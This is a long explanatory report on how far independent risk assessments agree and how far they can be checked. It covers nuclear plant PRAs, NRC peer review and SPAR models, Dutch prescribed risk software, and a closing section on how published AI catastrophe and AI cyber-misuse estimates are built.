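Shared data are one source of such correlation. Five ASSURANCE teams gave similar rupture rates for the ten-inch pipe, but three of them used exactly 10⁻⁷ per metre per year, so that figure probably has a common origin. Methods can be linked too, as at Ispra, where some teams calibrated SLIM with values from THERP. Analysts with the same training may also leave out the same accidents. Aven and colleagues warn that experts sometimes reach "an unwarranted consensus" in which group thinking replaces any admission of uncertainty.

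Cooke and Goossens go further and argue that agreement shouldn't be the goal of an expert study. Scientists come to agree through evidence, and a panel can't replace evidence that is missing. Agreement means more when the teams used different data and methods and had a real chance to disagree. Even then it is only indirect evidence, as the close medians of the Livermore and EPRI studies showed.

### Are comparisons safer than totals?

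A common reply is that an assessment's totals matter less than its comparisons. An analyst may misjudge how often each pipe breaks and still identify which one breaks most often. Regulators rely on the same idea when they judge a change in risk instead of the total.

Although shared errors make agreement between teams misleading, they can make comparisons within one team's analysis trustworthy. Suppose one accident is truly ten times as frequent as another, and an analyst's estimate of each has a standard deviation of 1 in base-10 logarithms. If the two errors are independent, the analyst puts the accidents in the wrong order 24 per cent of the time. If the errors have a correlation of 0.9, this falls to about 1 per cent.

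The six ASSURANCE teams that estimated frequencies largely agreed on which accident was most likely, but agreed only moderately on the order further down the list. For the eight of the eleven accidents that all six teams gave frequencies for, the average rank correlation between two teams was 0.62 in the first calculation, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. With common assumptions it was 0.51, or 0.63 after correcting team 5's doubtful figure for the truck's tank. Agreement on the ranking didn't improve even though the teams' frequencies had moved much closer together. One likely reason is that giving every pipe the same length also removed real differences between the accidents, which left more of them with similar frequencies.

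Individual rankings could also be badly wrong. In the first calculation, team 5 ranked the rupture of the ten-inch pipe as the most likely of the eleven accidents, and team 1 ranked it as the second least likely. A plant manager would have received conflicting advice about that pipe because of the misunderstanding over its length and use.

Comparisons are least reliable when the options differ in the thing that is uncertain. Suppose the owner of the four pumps can buy better ones, which halves each pump's failure probability to 0.005, or replace two of them with a different type that shares no common causes of failure with the others. An analyst who assumes independence finds that better pumps cut the system's failure probability by a factor of 16 and that the different type makes no difference. With a beta factor of 0.1, better pumps only halve the system's failure probability, while the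 different type reduces it by a factor of about 800. The ranking of the two options reverses because it depends on the same assumption as the total.

In DIGMAP, the teams agreed closely on the core damage frequency but not on whether software or hardware was the weaker part of the protection system. This is the opposite of what we would expect if the reply were right.

Some decisions also need the absolute value of the risk. Suppose a company can spend $1 million to halve the frequency of an accident that would cost $1 billion. Over 20 years, this avoids an expected loss of $10 million if the accident's frequency is 10⁻³ per year, but only $10,000 if it is 10⁻⁶. Two teams could agree that the measure halves the risk, and that no other measure does more, and still disagree about whether it is worth the money.

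## Written standards and peer review of plant risk models

In the early 1990s, American reactor owners sent the NRC a risk study for every plant, and the agency had to decide how much to trust the studies.

### Seventy-five studies of 108 reactors

In November 1988 the NRC asked all owners to search their plants for weaknesses that could lead to a severe accident. The owners were to identify the most likely accident sequences, estimate the overall probabilities of core damage and radioactive release, and reduce those probabilities if necessary (NRC, 1996). They submitted 75 studies covering 108 reactor units. The NRC compared the results in *Individual Plant Examination Program*, usually known by its report number, NUREG-1560.

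Camp, Dingman and colleagues report in *Core Damage Frequency (Reactor Design) Perspectives Based on IPE Results* that most core damage frequencies for boiling water reactors lay within a factor of ten of each other, with a few outliers. The frequencies for pressurised water reactors generally varied more within design groups than between them.

Some of these differences were real, because each team had assessed a different plant. Plants with more emergency generators or longer-lasting batteries cope better with a loss of grid power. But the owners had also made different assumptions. If a boiling water reactor fails to shut down, the operators have to inject boron to stop the chain reaction, and the time assumed to be available for this ranged from one to 45 minutes across the studies. Some owners of older plants also ignored possible leaks from pump seals that would have made an important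 cooling system useless, an omission that can make a plant look safer than other plants.

The reviewers tried to separate the two kinds of difference for several operator actions. One was lowering the reactor's pressure by hand so that low-pressure pumps can supply water. Even in the middle of the range, the estimated probabilities of failure for this action differed by a factor of about 30 to 100. Much of this difference was reasonable. For example, a low value for the Cooper plant in Nebraska applied to a slow accident in which the operators had up to four hours. But the lowest value, for Susquehanna in Pennsylvania, came directly from the owner's choice of method.

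Camp and colleagues warn that "consistency does not necessarily imply validity". An owner who assumes its plant is average will get a result close to everyone else's, whatever the plant is like. Camp and colleagues' explanations for the differences are plausible but unconfirmed, because no second team had analysed the same plant.

### Requirements and capability categories

In 1995 the NRC adopted a policy of using PRA in all regulatory matters as far as the methods and data allowed, so it needed a way to tell which studies were good enough. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) and the American Nuclear Society (ANS) wrote a standard that divides a PRA into technical elements such as initiating events, data and human reliability. Each element has a few high-level requirements and a longer list of supporting requirements, which describe what the analysts must do.

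Many supporting requirements come in up to three versions, called capability categories, with Category III the most demanding. Under requirement IE-A9, for example, a Category II analysis must include a search of the plant's own history for events that could have started an accident, but a Category I analysis need not. One PRA can reach different categories for different requirements, and the category needed depends on how the owner wants to use the PRA.

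Under requirement DA-D5, analysts must model significant common cause failure events with one of four named models, including the Multiple Greek Letter model, or justify an alternative. The plain beta factor model is not one of the four. This narrows the choice of model, but two teams can comply and still use different parameter values or group the components differently.

### How a peer review works

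The nuclear industry organises the reviews itself. The Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the industry's policy organisation, describes the procedure for new reactor types in *Performance of PRA Peer Reviews Using the ASME/ANS Advanced Non-LWR PRA Standard* (2020) and has a similar guide for existing reactors.

The owner first checks its own PRA against the standard. A team of specialists who did not work on the PRA then studies the documents, visits the plant where possible and questions the analysts. The reviewers agree on a capability category for each supporting requirement and record problems as "facts and observations". They need to examine only enough of the PRA to reach a consensus on each requirement.

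NEI calls this peer review a one-time evaluation. The owner needs another large review only after substantial changes to the PRA. SSHAC, by contrast, preferred reviewers to take part while a study was under way.

The NRC was concerned that reviewers might treat a peer review as an audit. In its positions on the standard, which Sandia National Laboratories has put online, it clarified that reviewers must also assess whether the assumptions are appropriate.

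### From a requirement to a finding

*Seismic PRA Peer Review Findings* (Fong and Pfefferkorn, 2016) gives examples of findings and owners' replies, shortened and altered for illustration. One example concerns requirement DA-C2, under which analysts must collect failure data from their own plant for the types of component in their model.

The reviewers objected that some of the general industry data in the PRA were "quite dated". They also thought the analysts had counted faults that would not disable a component during an accident. The small leaks in the EuReDatA example raised the same problem.

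The owner replied that the plant's own data were ten years old and that the types of failure appeared to match the model. It added that minor changes in failure rates would have a negligible effect. Fong and Pfefferkorn, who worked for the NRC, were not satisfied, because the owner had not defined "minor" or "negligible".

A short calculation would have been more convincing. If newer data raised the failure probability of each of the four pumps from 0.01 to 0.012, then with a beta factor of 0.1, the probability of losing all four would rise from 1.0×10⁻³ to 1.2×10⁻³. If the plant loses grid power 0.05 times a year, the estimated core damage frequency would rise by 10⁻⁵ per year. Whether that increase is negligible depends on the decision the estimate is used for.

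In another example, reviewers found no evidence that the analysts had checked a sample of the less important minimal cut sets, as required by QU-D5. The owner answered that the analysts had done so while drafting the model and that the standard did not require a record. Fong and Pfefferkorn accepted this answer, but an outsider still couldn't confirm that anyone had made the check.

Owners once had to report old findings in each application until a new peer review re-examined them. An NRC paper quotes a working group's complaint that this was a burden with "minimal benefit". In 2017 the NRC accepted a procedure that lets an independent team confirm that the owner has resolved a finding. If the owner resolved it by introducing a new method, that part of the PRA needs a new peer review.

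### What the regulator no longer checks

The NRC explains how it uses the results in Regulatory Guide 1.200, *Acceptability of Probabilistic Risk Assessment Results for Risk-Informed Activities* (2020). If a PRA meets the standard and has passed a peer review, NRC staff don't need to review it in depth. They concentrate on the key assumptions and the problems the peer reviewers identified. Staff may still look more closely at unusual applications and new methods.

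This saves a lot of work, but it also means NRC staff may never examine a mistake the peer reviewers missed. The agency's own plant models do give it another way to notice an odd result.

The current version of the guide gives peer reviewers a larger role. An official told the NRC's advisory committee that a key element of the revision was to let owners use peer review to adopt newly developed methods. Such methods previously went through regulatory review. NEI notes that a peer review team's acceptance of a method is not regulatory approval.

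### Judging a change in risk

Owners often use a PRA to support a request for a change, such as testing equipment less often. Under Regulatory Guide 1.174, NRC staff look at how much the change would increase the core damage frequency. They regard an increase of less than 10⁻⁶ per reactor-year as very small and will usually consider the request whatever the plant's total frequency. If the increase is between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵, they consider the request if the owner can show that the total is below 10⁻⁴. They would not normally consider a larger increase. The limits for a large early release of radioactive material are ten times lower.

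Suppose the owner of the four pumps wants to test them half as often, which would raise each pump's failure probability from 0.01 to 0.02. The table shows the effect on the accident sequence that starts with a loss of grid power.

| Assumption about common causes | Frequency before (per year) | Frequency after | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pumps fail independently | 5×10⁻¹⁰ | 8×10⁻⁹ | 7.5×10⁻⁹ |
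| Beta factor of 0.05 | 2.5×10⁻⁵ | 5×10⁻⁵ | 2.5×10⁻⁵ |
| Beta factor of 0.1 | 5×10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁴ | 5×10⁻⁵ |
| Beta factor of 0.2 | 10⁻⁴ | 2×10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁴ |

The increase in risk is far below the lowest limit if the pumps fail independently, but above the highest limit with any of the three beta factors. In this case, the change in risk is no more reliable a guide than the total risk.

For this reason among others, the NRC does not base its decision on the number alone. The owner must also show that the plant would keep enough defence in depth, meaning several independent layers of protection. The owner must preserve safety margins, such as the gap between the pressure a pipe can withstand and the pressure engineers expect in an accident. It must also comply with the regulations and monitor the effects of the change.

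An engineer who considers defence in depth would ask what protects the pumps from a shared cause of failure, even if the PRA gives an increase of only 7.5×10⁻⁹. But the answer depends on judgement, so this safeguard can also vary between reviewers.

### Testing key assumptions

NUREG-1855, the guidance on uncertainty by Drouin and colleagues, describes how analysts can find the assumptions that matter to a decision. The analysts list the sources of uncertainty, replace each important assumption with a reasonable alternative, recalculate, and check whether the result crosses a limit.

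In the pump example, independence is a key assumption because dropping it moves the increase from below the limits to above them. Any beta factor between 0.05 and 0.2 puts the increase above the limits, so the choice of value within that range is not a key assumption, and analysts can disagree about it by a factor of four without affecting the decision.

EPRI wrote companion guidance that includes a shorter list of likely modelling issues for analysts to consider at their own plant. It also deals with a mistake in combining uncertain data. Suppose two valves of the same type each have a mean failure probability of 0.001 with an error factor of 10. An analyst who multiplies the means gets 10⁻⁶ for the failure of both. But the valves share the same unknown failure rate, so if it is high for one, it is high for the other. For a lognormal distribution, the correct mean is:

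0.001² × exp(σ²) ≈ 7×10⁻⁶, where σ = ln 10 / 1.645 ≈ 1.4

The software can make this correction if the analyst tells it which components share data.

Such tests are limited because analysts can vary only the assumptions they know they have made. An ASSURANCE team that took a pipe length of 800 metres for granted might not have listed it as an assumption. Peer reviewers are supposed to spot such gaps, but they may take the same things for granted.

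### Sharing records of common cause failures

Some disagreement about common cause failures persists because no country has enough of these failures to study. Several countries therefore set up the International Common Cause Failure Data Exchange in 1994, and the Nuclear Energy Agency has run it since 1997. *The International Common Cause Failure Data Exchange (ICDE) Project* (Chatri, Azhar and colleagues, 2026) reports that the nine current members operate 202 reactor units, nearly half the world's total. Their database contains 2,197 events, including 173 in which every component in the group failed.

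The records also include how long each group of similar components was observed, so analysts can calculate failure rates. For centrifugal pumps, the members recorded 48 complete failures in 40,242 group-years, or about one every 840 years per group. For diesel generators, they recorded 36 in 7,259 group-years, or about one every 200 years per group. These figures mix groups of different sizes, and two components are more likely to fail together than four, so analysts can't apply them directly to a particular plant.

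The most common cause of complete failures was human action in design or operation, not faulty manufacturing. The same staff often maintain all the components in a group and follow the same procedure, so one mistake can affect every component. Chatri and colleagues suggest assigning different people to the redundant components, a remedy an analyst would not find by only adjusting a beta factor.

The members have also used the records for diesel generators and pumps to estimate the parameters that a PRA needs. Their central estimates were similar to those published in German and Swedish handbooks. This is only mildly reassuring, because Germany and Sweden both contribute to the exchange, so the underlying events may overlap.

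The trial also showed that some data sets were statistically inhomogeneous, meaning failure rates differed too much between groups for a single average to describe them well. Plants differ in design and maintenance, and a minor fault may be reportable in one country but not in another. Analysts still have to decide which events apply to their plant and how to convert a written description into a number. They can also repeat the mistakes KWU warned about at Grohnde if they transfer data between groups of different sizes.

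For digital equipment, the database has only ten events from 59 group-years. That is far too little data to establish how often identical software fails everywhere at once, a rate the DIGMAP teams had to assume.

Outsiders can't check the estimates against the original records and must rely on published summaries. NEA's *Summary of Phase VIII of the International Common-Cause Failure Data Exchange Project* (2025) explains that only members who have contributed data can see the database, because confidentiality is a condition of the project. Without confidentiality, members might not share their failure data.

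### Did the estimates move closer together?

No published study appears to measure whether the standard and the peer reviews reduced the spread between teams' results. A direct test would be to have several teams assess the same plant, each following the standard and passing a peer review, and then compare the results.

Comparing today's core damage frequencies with those from the 1990s would not answer the question. Owners have since repaired weaknesses and collected better data, so both the plants and the analyses have changed. If the frequencies are now more alike, that may also be because analysts copied each other's methods.

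The Halden simulator study is indirect evidence that disagreement remained common among specialists. The crews took part two years after the NRC first issued Regulatory Guide 1.200, and the teams' predictions still differed widely. But many of the teams were not American, and they did not have to pass a peer review, so the study does not show that the standard failed.

It is easier to show that written standards and peer review document disagreement. Plant owners now have to state their assumptions, and reviewers record their objections. A regulator can then see, for example, that a result depends on ten-year-old data, which the total risk estimate alone would not show.

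Critics argue that this kind of review tests whether analysts followed the rules, not whether the answer is right. Most of the standard's requirements do concern the analysts' work, and two PRAs with very different results could satisfy them. In its comments on an early draft of the standard, the NRC questioned whether the rules on reviewers' qualifications were strict enough for reviewers to catch serious deficiencies. A later NRC working paper still listed the reviewers' technical qualifications as an issue.

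In 2000, the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American campaign group, made the broader criticism that the plant studies assumed full compliance with safety requirements, although plants reported more than a thousand violations a year. The studies also assumed no design faults and no damage from ageing. Peer reviewers may share such assumptions.

Under the NRC's guide, a PRA must represent the plant as its owner actually built and operates it, and reviewers can compare the model with the plant during their visit. That comparison should catch a missing valve or an outdated procedure, but not a design fault that nobody has found yet.

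Supporters of peer review can also reply that the accident record is too short for anyone to check a core damage frequency against the true value. Without knowing that value, reviewers can still find mistakes such as the mix-up of units in DIGMAP. This is a good reason to hold peer reviews, but it doesn't justify treating a PRA that has passed one as accurate to within a factor of two, or even ten.

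### The rules in late 2026

The latest version of Regulatory Guide 1.200 is from December 2020, according to NRC's *Power Reactors (Division 1)*, a list last updated in August 2025. That version endorses the 2009 edition of the standard, with exceptions and clarifications. The two societies have since issued newer editions, including ASME's *Standard for Level 1/Large Early Release Frequency Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (2024).

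Reactors that don't use ordinary water as a coolant have a separate standard, which the NRC endorsed for trial use in a March 2022 guide. The NRC reissued that guide with minimal changes in August 2026 as *Acceptability of Probabilistic Risk Assessment Results for Non-Light Water Reactor Risk-Informed Activities* (2026).

In June 2026 the NRC also published Regulatory Guide 1.261, *Guidance for Technology-Inclusive Risk-Informed Change Evaluation*. In it, the agency accepts, with clarifications, an NEI method for evaluating changes to facilities that use the industry's newer risk-informed approach to licensing.

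Both guides came out during a wider reform. Executive Order 14300, which President Trump signed in May 2025, directed the NRC to overhaul its regulations and guidance by November 2026. The trial guide changed little, which suggests that the NRC was still relying on a written standard and peer review for new reactor types more than a year after the order. The order's effect on the guides for existing reactors is less clear.

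## Regulators' own models and prescribed software

Peer reviewers can correct a plant owner's risk model, but the owner's analysts still choose most of what goes into it. Regulators have tried to rely less on those analysts in two ways. The NRC keeps its own risk models of American reactors. The Dutch government requires everyone who calculates the risk around a hazardous chemical plant to use the same software and manual.

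### The NRC's second opinion

Idaho National Laboratory, a government research centre, builds the NRC's Standardized Plant Analysis Risk (SPAR) models so that the agency can check the owners' analyses. According to NRC's *Status of the Standardized Plant Analysis Risk Models*, the models grew out of two sets of simplified event trees that analysts used in the early 1980s to study incidents. Work on the current models began in 1993, and they now combine event trees with fault trees, as an owner's PRA does.

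The laboratory builds all the models with standard event trees and industry-wide failure data, and the NRC's analysts estimate the probability of operator errors with SPAR-H. These common rules should prevent some of the differences that made the owners' studies of the 1990s hard to compare, such as differences in the time allowed for injecting boron.

Each model must still describe a particular plant, including how many pumps and generators it has, which power supplies they share, and what the operators' procedures require. The NRC aims for models that represent the plant as its owner built and operates it, "to the extent practical". Its modellers depend on the owner for much of this information and based their common cause groups partly on the owners' PRAs. A mistake in the owner's documents can therefore end up in both the NRC's model and the owner's.

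Using industry-wide data can also misstate the risk at a particular plant. If the pumps at one plant fail twice as often as the average, a model that uses the average will understate that plant's risk. The owner's records might show the problem, but a single plant has so few failures that a high rate may just be chance.

### From a broken pump to a colour

When NRC inspectors find a problem at a plant, the agency grades it by how much it raised the core damage frequency. An increase below 10⁻⁶ per reactor-year is green, up to 10⁻⁵ is white, up to 10⁻⁴ is yellow, and anything higher is red. Problems graded worse lead to more inspections. The agency's analysts use the SPAR models for the most detailed stage of this grading.

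Suppose inspectors find that one of the four pumps in the earlier example had been unable to start for 30 days. The plant loses grid power 0.05 times a year, and the beta factor is 0.1. If the fault could only have affected that pump, the probability that the other three fail together is still about 10⁻³, almost the same as the earlier probability that all four fail. The fault adds about 3×10⁻⁹ to the core damage frequency for the year, so the finding is green.

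If nobody can rule out a shared cause, the beta factor implies a 10 per cent chance that whatever disabled the first pump would have disabled the others too:

0.05 × 0.1 × 30/365 ≈ 4×10⁻⁴

The finding is now red. The owner might point out that the other three pumps had passed their tests. The NRC's analyst might reply that the same maintenance mistake could easily have affected all four. Even with the same model and the same data, their risk estimates could differ by a factor of more than 100,000.

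Estimates of operator error can also change a finding's colour. In the earlier SPAR-H example, one analyst's probability of a diagnosis error was five times the other's. If a finding's risk increase is proportional to that probability, an increase of 5×10⁻⁷ under the lower estimate becomes 2.5×10⁻⁶ under the higher one, and the grade goes from green to white.

For a serious finding, the NRC first issues a preliminary grade, which the owner can contest in writing or at a meeting with the staff before the agency decides. This lets the owner correct facts about the plant, but the NRC is judging a dispute in which its own model supports one side.

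The agency also uses the models to assess incidents. It set up a programme for this in 1979, after an outside review of its risk assessment work, according to its *Status of the Accident Sequence Precursor Program*. Staff search the owners' incident reports for events that could have led to core damage. The analyst treats what went wrong as certain and calculates the chance that the remaining protection would have failed. For example, if the four-pump plant loses grid power, the chance of core damage is about 10⁻³, even if all the pumps then start.

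### What agreement between the two models is worth

*Atomic Speedometers*, by the campaign group Union of Concerned Scientists, compares a plant owner's PRA to a car's speedometer and a SPAR model to a police radar gun. The comparison is too generous to the SPAR model, because a radar gun measures the car's speed, whereas a SPAR model is a second calculation. The group itself notes that nobody can measure accident risk directly.

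The group also writes that the NRC has put considerable effort into understanding why the two sets of results differ and, where appropriate, reducing the differences. *SPAR Model Structural Efficiencies* (Schroeder, Henry and Ma, 2013) describes joint work by the NRC and EPRI on the issues that most affect the core damage frequency in both kinds of model. Such work can expose mistakes in either kind, but it also makes later agreement less informative, because the modellers have seen each other's answers. Models with different contents can also produce similar totals, as in DIGMAP.

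The NRC has therefore also checked part of the SPAR models against simulations. Its analysts used the program MELCOR to calculate how accidents would develop at two plants, Surry and Peach Bottom, and whether the equipment the SPAR models treat as sufficient would prevent core damage. As the four-pump example showed, a mistake about how much equipment is needed can change the result a great deal. The simulations confirmed many of the SPAR assumptions. MELCOR is also a model, but it calculates temperatures and water levels from physics, so it is unlikely to contain the same mistake as a fault tree.

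The NRC was still working with the models in 2025, when it issued a new edition of its analysts' handbook and featured them in a conference exhibit, *From Data to Decisions*.

### Why the Netherlands chose one program

Dutch law bans houses and schools where the individual risk from a hazardous plant exceeds 10⁻⁶ per year. The contour marking this limit can determine whether a building project goes ahead, and its position used to depend on which consultant calculated it.

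In *Benchmark risk analysis models* (2002), RIVM, the Dutch public health institute, compared five sets of tools on an invented plant to test how much the choice of tools mattered. The participants were supposed to follow the "coloured books", the national guidelines for such calculations, but all departed from them somewhere. Some did so because of their software, some because a rule was impractical, and some because they disagreed with it. RIVM doubted that the authorities would notice such departures in a real study.

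The results still mostly lay within a factor of ten of each other. RIVM considered this a tremendous improvement on earlier exercises and thought further progress would be difficult unless the guidelines became law. But a factor of ten can decide whether a site meets a fixed legal limit. If one consultant calculates a risk of 5×10⁻⁷ at a building site and another 5×10⁻⁶, a school could be built there under the first result but not the second.

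Uijt de Haag, Gooijer and colleagues (2013) report in *Evaluation of the Use of the Prescribed Quantitative Risk Assessment Method* that the government chose one package in 2006 and made it compulsory in 2008. The package, SAFETI-NL, is a restricted version of the software Technica had brought to the first ammonia exercise. According to RIVM's *Toepassingsgebied, uitgangspunten en beperkingen van het Rekenvoorschrift Omgevingsveiligheid en Safeti-NL* (2026), the government also standardised so that experts would argue about the method once, at national level, instead of in every permit application.

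### What the rules fix and what they leave open

The manual specifies which accidents to include, how often each occurs and how likely a release is to ignite. For a storage tank at atmospheric pressure, it lists three accidents: the whole contents escape at once, escape within ten minutes, or leak through a 10-millimetre hole. The software then calculates the risk to someone who is outdoors and unprotected all year. The ASSURANCE teams had disagreed about several of these points.

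Analysts still have to describe the plant, including its vessels and pipes, the amounts they hold, and the pressures. Where the manual offers options or doesn't cover a situation, they must choose an approach and justify it. Uijt de Haag and colleagues found that some analysts accepted the software's default values and so ignored what would flow out of connected pipes.

Part of the problem was inexperience. Anyone could get a licence after a four-day course, and by 2010 about 190 organisations had one, although the country produced only about 250 risk analyses a year. The quality of the analyses varied widely. The software made the work look easier than it was, and it attracted environmental consultants who had never done such calculations.

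Common software makes the work easier to check. An official can open the analyst's input file and repeat the calculation. Officials who did so sometimes found that the file didn't match the written report, often because someone had copied an accident scenario incorrectly. Uijt de Haag and colleagues, who work for RIVM, conclude that results have become much more uniform. They cite evaluation studies and users' opinions, but no new exercise in which several analysts assess the same plant.

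### A test case at the filling station

The sharpest criticism came from the Hazardous Substances Council, a Dutch advisory body. *Rituals in Risk Evaluation for Land-Use Planning* (van Xanten, Pietersen and colleagues, 2013) describes the council's study of one accident, the explosion of a road tanker delivering liquefied petroleum gas (LPG) to a filling station. If the tank bursts, the liquid boils almost instantly and can produce a fireball. This accident determines how far houses must be from such a station.

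The Council traced the official frequency of tank failure to three studies from 1969 to 1975, mostly of steam vessels. Around 1980, Dutch analysts lowered the figure at least tenfold without a thorough explanation. The resulting explosion frequency was 0.7 to 2.5×10⁻⁷ per year. British regulators used 10⁻⁵ for fixed tanks, which is 40 to 140 times as high. The British figure may be too cautious, but it came from more recent data on pressure vessels.

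Small changes in this frequency can move the contour considerably. For a station that sells 1,000 cubic metres of LPG a year and receives it from tankers without heat insulation, the 10⁻⁶ contour lay 50 metres from the filling point. It moved to 100 metres if an explosion during unloading was 50 per cent more likely, and to 190 metres if it was ten times as likely. Two analysts who use the prescribed frequency will both put the contour at 50 metres. Van Xanten and colleagues call this robustness artificial, because it comes from a policy decision and hides how sensitive the result is to the frequency.

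They also object that the method doesn't reflect how well a plant is run. It gives a tank the same failure frequency whether the site is managed well or badly, so investing in better maintenance usually doesn't lower the calculated risk. Uijt de Haag and colleagues acknowledge that users consider this an important drawback.

Some of the Dutch assumptions are pessimistic. For one type of tanker explosion, the prescribed formula for deaths from heat gave a radius of 200 metres for the area where at least half the people would die, while two other formulas gave 130 and 70 metres. In *An international comparison of four quantitative risk assessment approaches* (Gooijer, Cornil and Lenoble, 2012), experts from Britain, France, the Netherlands and the Belgian region of Wallonia assessed an invented LPG storage plant with their national methods. The methods differed greatly, but the safety distances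 were similar, which may be partly because errors in opposite directions offset each other.

In its 2026 note, RIVM defends the method as good enough for its purpose, which is to draw zones in a uniform way. It concedes that the software assumes open ground, with no buildings in the way of a gas cloud, and that analysts would need to do further work to calculate accurately how much gas would reach a particular address. The defence is a good argument for treating two similar plants alike, but it is less convincing for the size of the zones, because the legal limit is a probability of death. If the true explosion frequency is ten times the prescribed one, people living just outside the official contour face more risk than the law allows.

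### The same bug in every calculation

A mistake in prescribed software affects everyone who uses the feature concerned. Until the end of 2024, the compulsory version of Safeti-NL had a bug in its modelling of fires in warehouses storing toxic substances. *Safeti-NL versie 9.2* (Geertzema, Pompe and Uijt de Haag, 2025) explains that the program ignored the building's effect on toxic material that escaped unburned. The building keeps more of this material near the ground, so the calculated risk zones were too small. In one case, the calculated area inside the risk contour was 60 to 100 per cent larger with the newer software.

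Analysts using the old version could all have agreed perfectly about that warehouse without revealing the problem. It came to light because consultants ran two versions of the program on the same plants. In *Consequentieonderzoek / NERI*, Schulenberg, op den Dries and Mentink (2024) recalculated the risk for 59 companies to find out what a planned update would change, which was in effect a small benchmark exercise between an old model and a new one.

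The contour grew for 19 of the 59 companies, and at one of them it now included a building where people need particular protection. The consultants had picked many companies because they expected a change there, so the share would be lower among all Dutch plants. The consultants couldn't explain why the zones around some toxic liquids had grown. RIVM later traced this to another correction that made the program also count lower concentrations of the gas.

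More errors have turned up since. In *Patch Safeti NL 9.2 en binnenkort verwachte publicaties* (2026), RIVM told users that the new version could lose the danger thresholds for mixtures containing toxic substances when someone reopened a file. The zone showing where a toxic cloud could be dangerous might then be too small or missing, and the fault was not always easy to see. A patch fixed it, but the thresholds for sulphur trioxide were still too high because of a wrong molecular weight. But once RIVM finds such an error, it can warn every user at once, which nobody could do when each consultant had different software.

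### When the legal answer is out of date

The ministry does not always make new findings compulsory straight away, because a larger contour may include existing houses. RIVM's *Consequence study SAFETI-NL 8*, prepared for an earlier update, found that 2 of 149 situations could become unacceptable. RIVM still advises analysts to take the latest findings into account, so an analyst may have one answer that the law requires and another that RIVM considers better.

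The rules have also become stricter about exceptions. In 2013 an analyst could propose a different model for a particular plant if it was demonstrably better, well documented and available to competitors. There had been only two requests in five years. One lacked the necessary information. The other was for a model that predicted shorter flames at a gas processing plant, and it was acceptable if others could use the model too. According to RIVM's 2026 note, the regulations allow no other software and no departure from the prescribed inputs.

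The current version, 9.2, became compulsory on 1 January 2025. The *Regeling van de Staatssecretaris van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat van 10 december 2024* (Staatscourant, 2024) allows operators of certain existing pipelines to keep calculations from the old version as long as their operations don't change. Two otherwise identical pipelines can therefore have different official risk figures if one is older.

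The government also planned to extend the software to high-pressure natural gas pipelines in July 2026. Geertzema and colleagues report that the program's failure frequencies for these pipelines come unchanged from an older package. Anyone with a licence can reproduce the final contour exactly, but outsiders cannot check or recalculate the frequencies it depends on because the details behind them are not public. RIVM wants the documentation published, or new frequencies derived from public data.

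Van Xanten and colleagues suggested keeping the fixed calculation for zoning and adding a separate safety assessment of each plant. The owner would still get a standard contour, and the authorities would also see how likely each serious accident was, what its effects would be, and which measures could prevent it.

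## What outsiders can check in an AI catastrophe estimate

An AI catastrophe estimate is a stated probability or frequency of very large harm from an AI system or from AI development. A Dutch official who doubts a consultant's risk contour can open the input file and rerun the calculation, but people who publish AI catastrophe estimates often provide no such file. Some give only a number, others split it into steps, and a few groups now build models with dozens of inputs.

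### Forecasts of the largest harms

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith wrote an early step-by-step estimate in 2021, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* He gave probabilities to six claims, each on the assumption that the earlier ones were true. They began with the claim that people would be able to build AI systems capable of strategic planning by 2070, and ended with such systems permanently disempowering humanity and this being a catastrophe. He then multiplied them:

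0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05

Carlsmith later raised his total to more than 10 per cent. Reviewers who assigned their own probabilities got totals from far below 0.1 per cent to more than 77 per cent. Multiplying the probabilities of six steps magnifies modest disagreements about each one. Someone who gives every step 50 per cent gets a total of 1.6 per cent, while someone who gives every step 90 per cent gets 53 per cent. One reviewer, Nate Soares, also objected to the format because he thought splitting a forecast into many steps tends to make the total too low.

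In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting contests. Participants made forecasts alone and then debated them in teams over several months. The median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38 per cent, and the median AI expert put it at 3 per cent. The debates did little to close the gap. In a later project, the Institute had people worried about AI and sceptics discuss the subject for eight weeks. At the end, the median was still 20 per cent in the worried group and 0.12 per cent among the sceptics.

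The Institute had defined the outcomes carefully, so unclear wording probably explains less of this disagreement than it did at the ammonia store. The participants also had access to each other's arguments.

Nobody can check a forecast for 2100 in time to use the result, but the tournament also included some forecasts for earlier dates. The median superforecaster expected an AI system to reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the median expert expected it in 2030. It happened in 2025, so both groups had underestimated the pace of progress. That is a reason to be wary of both, but it doesn't show whose risk estimate is closer.

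### One ransomware attack in ten factors

Misuse of AI by criminals is easier to break into parts. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine models of cyberattacks in a project led by the research organisation SaferAI. Each model has the same basic form:

expected yearly damage = attackers × attacks per attacker × chance of success × damage per successful attack

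The chance of success is itself a product of probabilities, one for each step the attackers must complete, much like an accident sequence in a reactor PRA. The modellers first estimated each factor without AI, then asked how it would change if attackers had an AI system that could solve tasks of a given difficulty on two tests of hacking skill, Cybench and BountyBench.

Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts the modellers invited answered these questions for one model, which covered a ransomware attack on a small or medium-sized company. Each expert had to give 50 best guesses, one for each of ten factors at each of five levels of difficulty, along with the highest and lowest plausible values and a confidence level for each range. The experts then discussed their answers at a workshop and answered again.

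The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, perhaps partly because a probability can't exceed 1. Murray and colleagues also tested whether experts gave wider ranges when their best guesses were far from the group's average, as they arguably should. The correlation ranged from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another, and averaged 0.38. One expert's value for attacks with AI was only a third of the value without AI, apparently because the expert had overlooked the starting figure. An organiser can notice that kind of mistake without knowing how many attacks will happen.

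The modellers also had a language model answer in the roles of five imaginary experts. For the ransomware attack, the model's probabilities were within 6 per cent of the human experts' on average, but its quantities were up to 70 per cent lower. Its estimate of the increase in total risk could be less than a tenth of theirs. Even if the probabilities match, when the number of attackers, the attacks per attacker and the damage are all 70 per cent lower, multiplying them gives a total that is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or about a thirty-seventh, of the human experts' figure.

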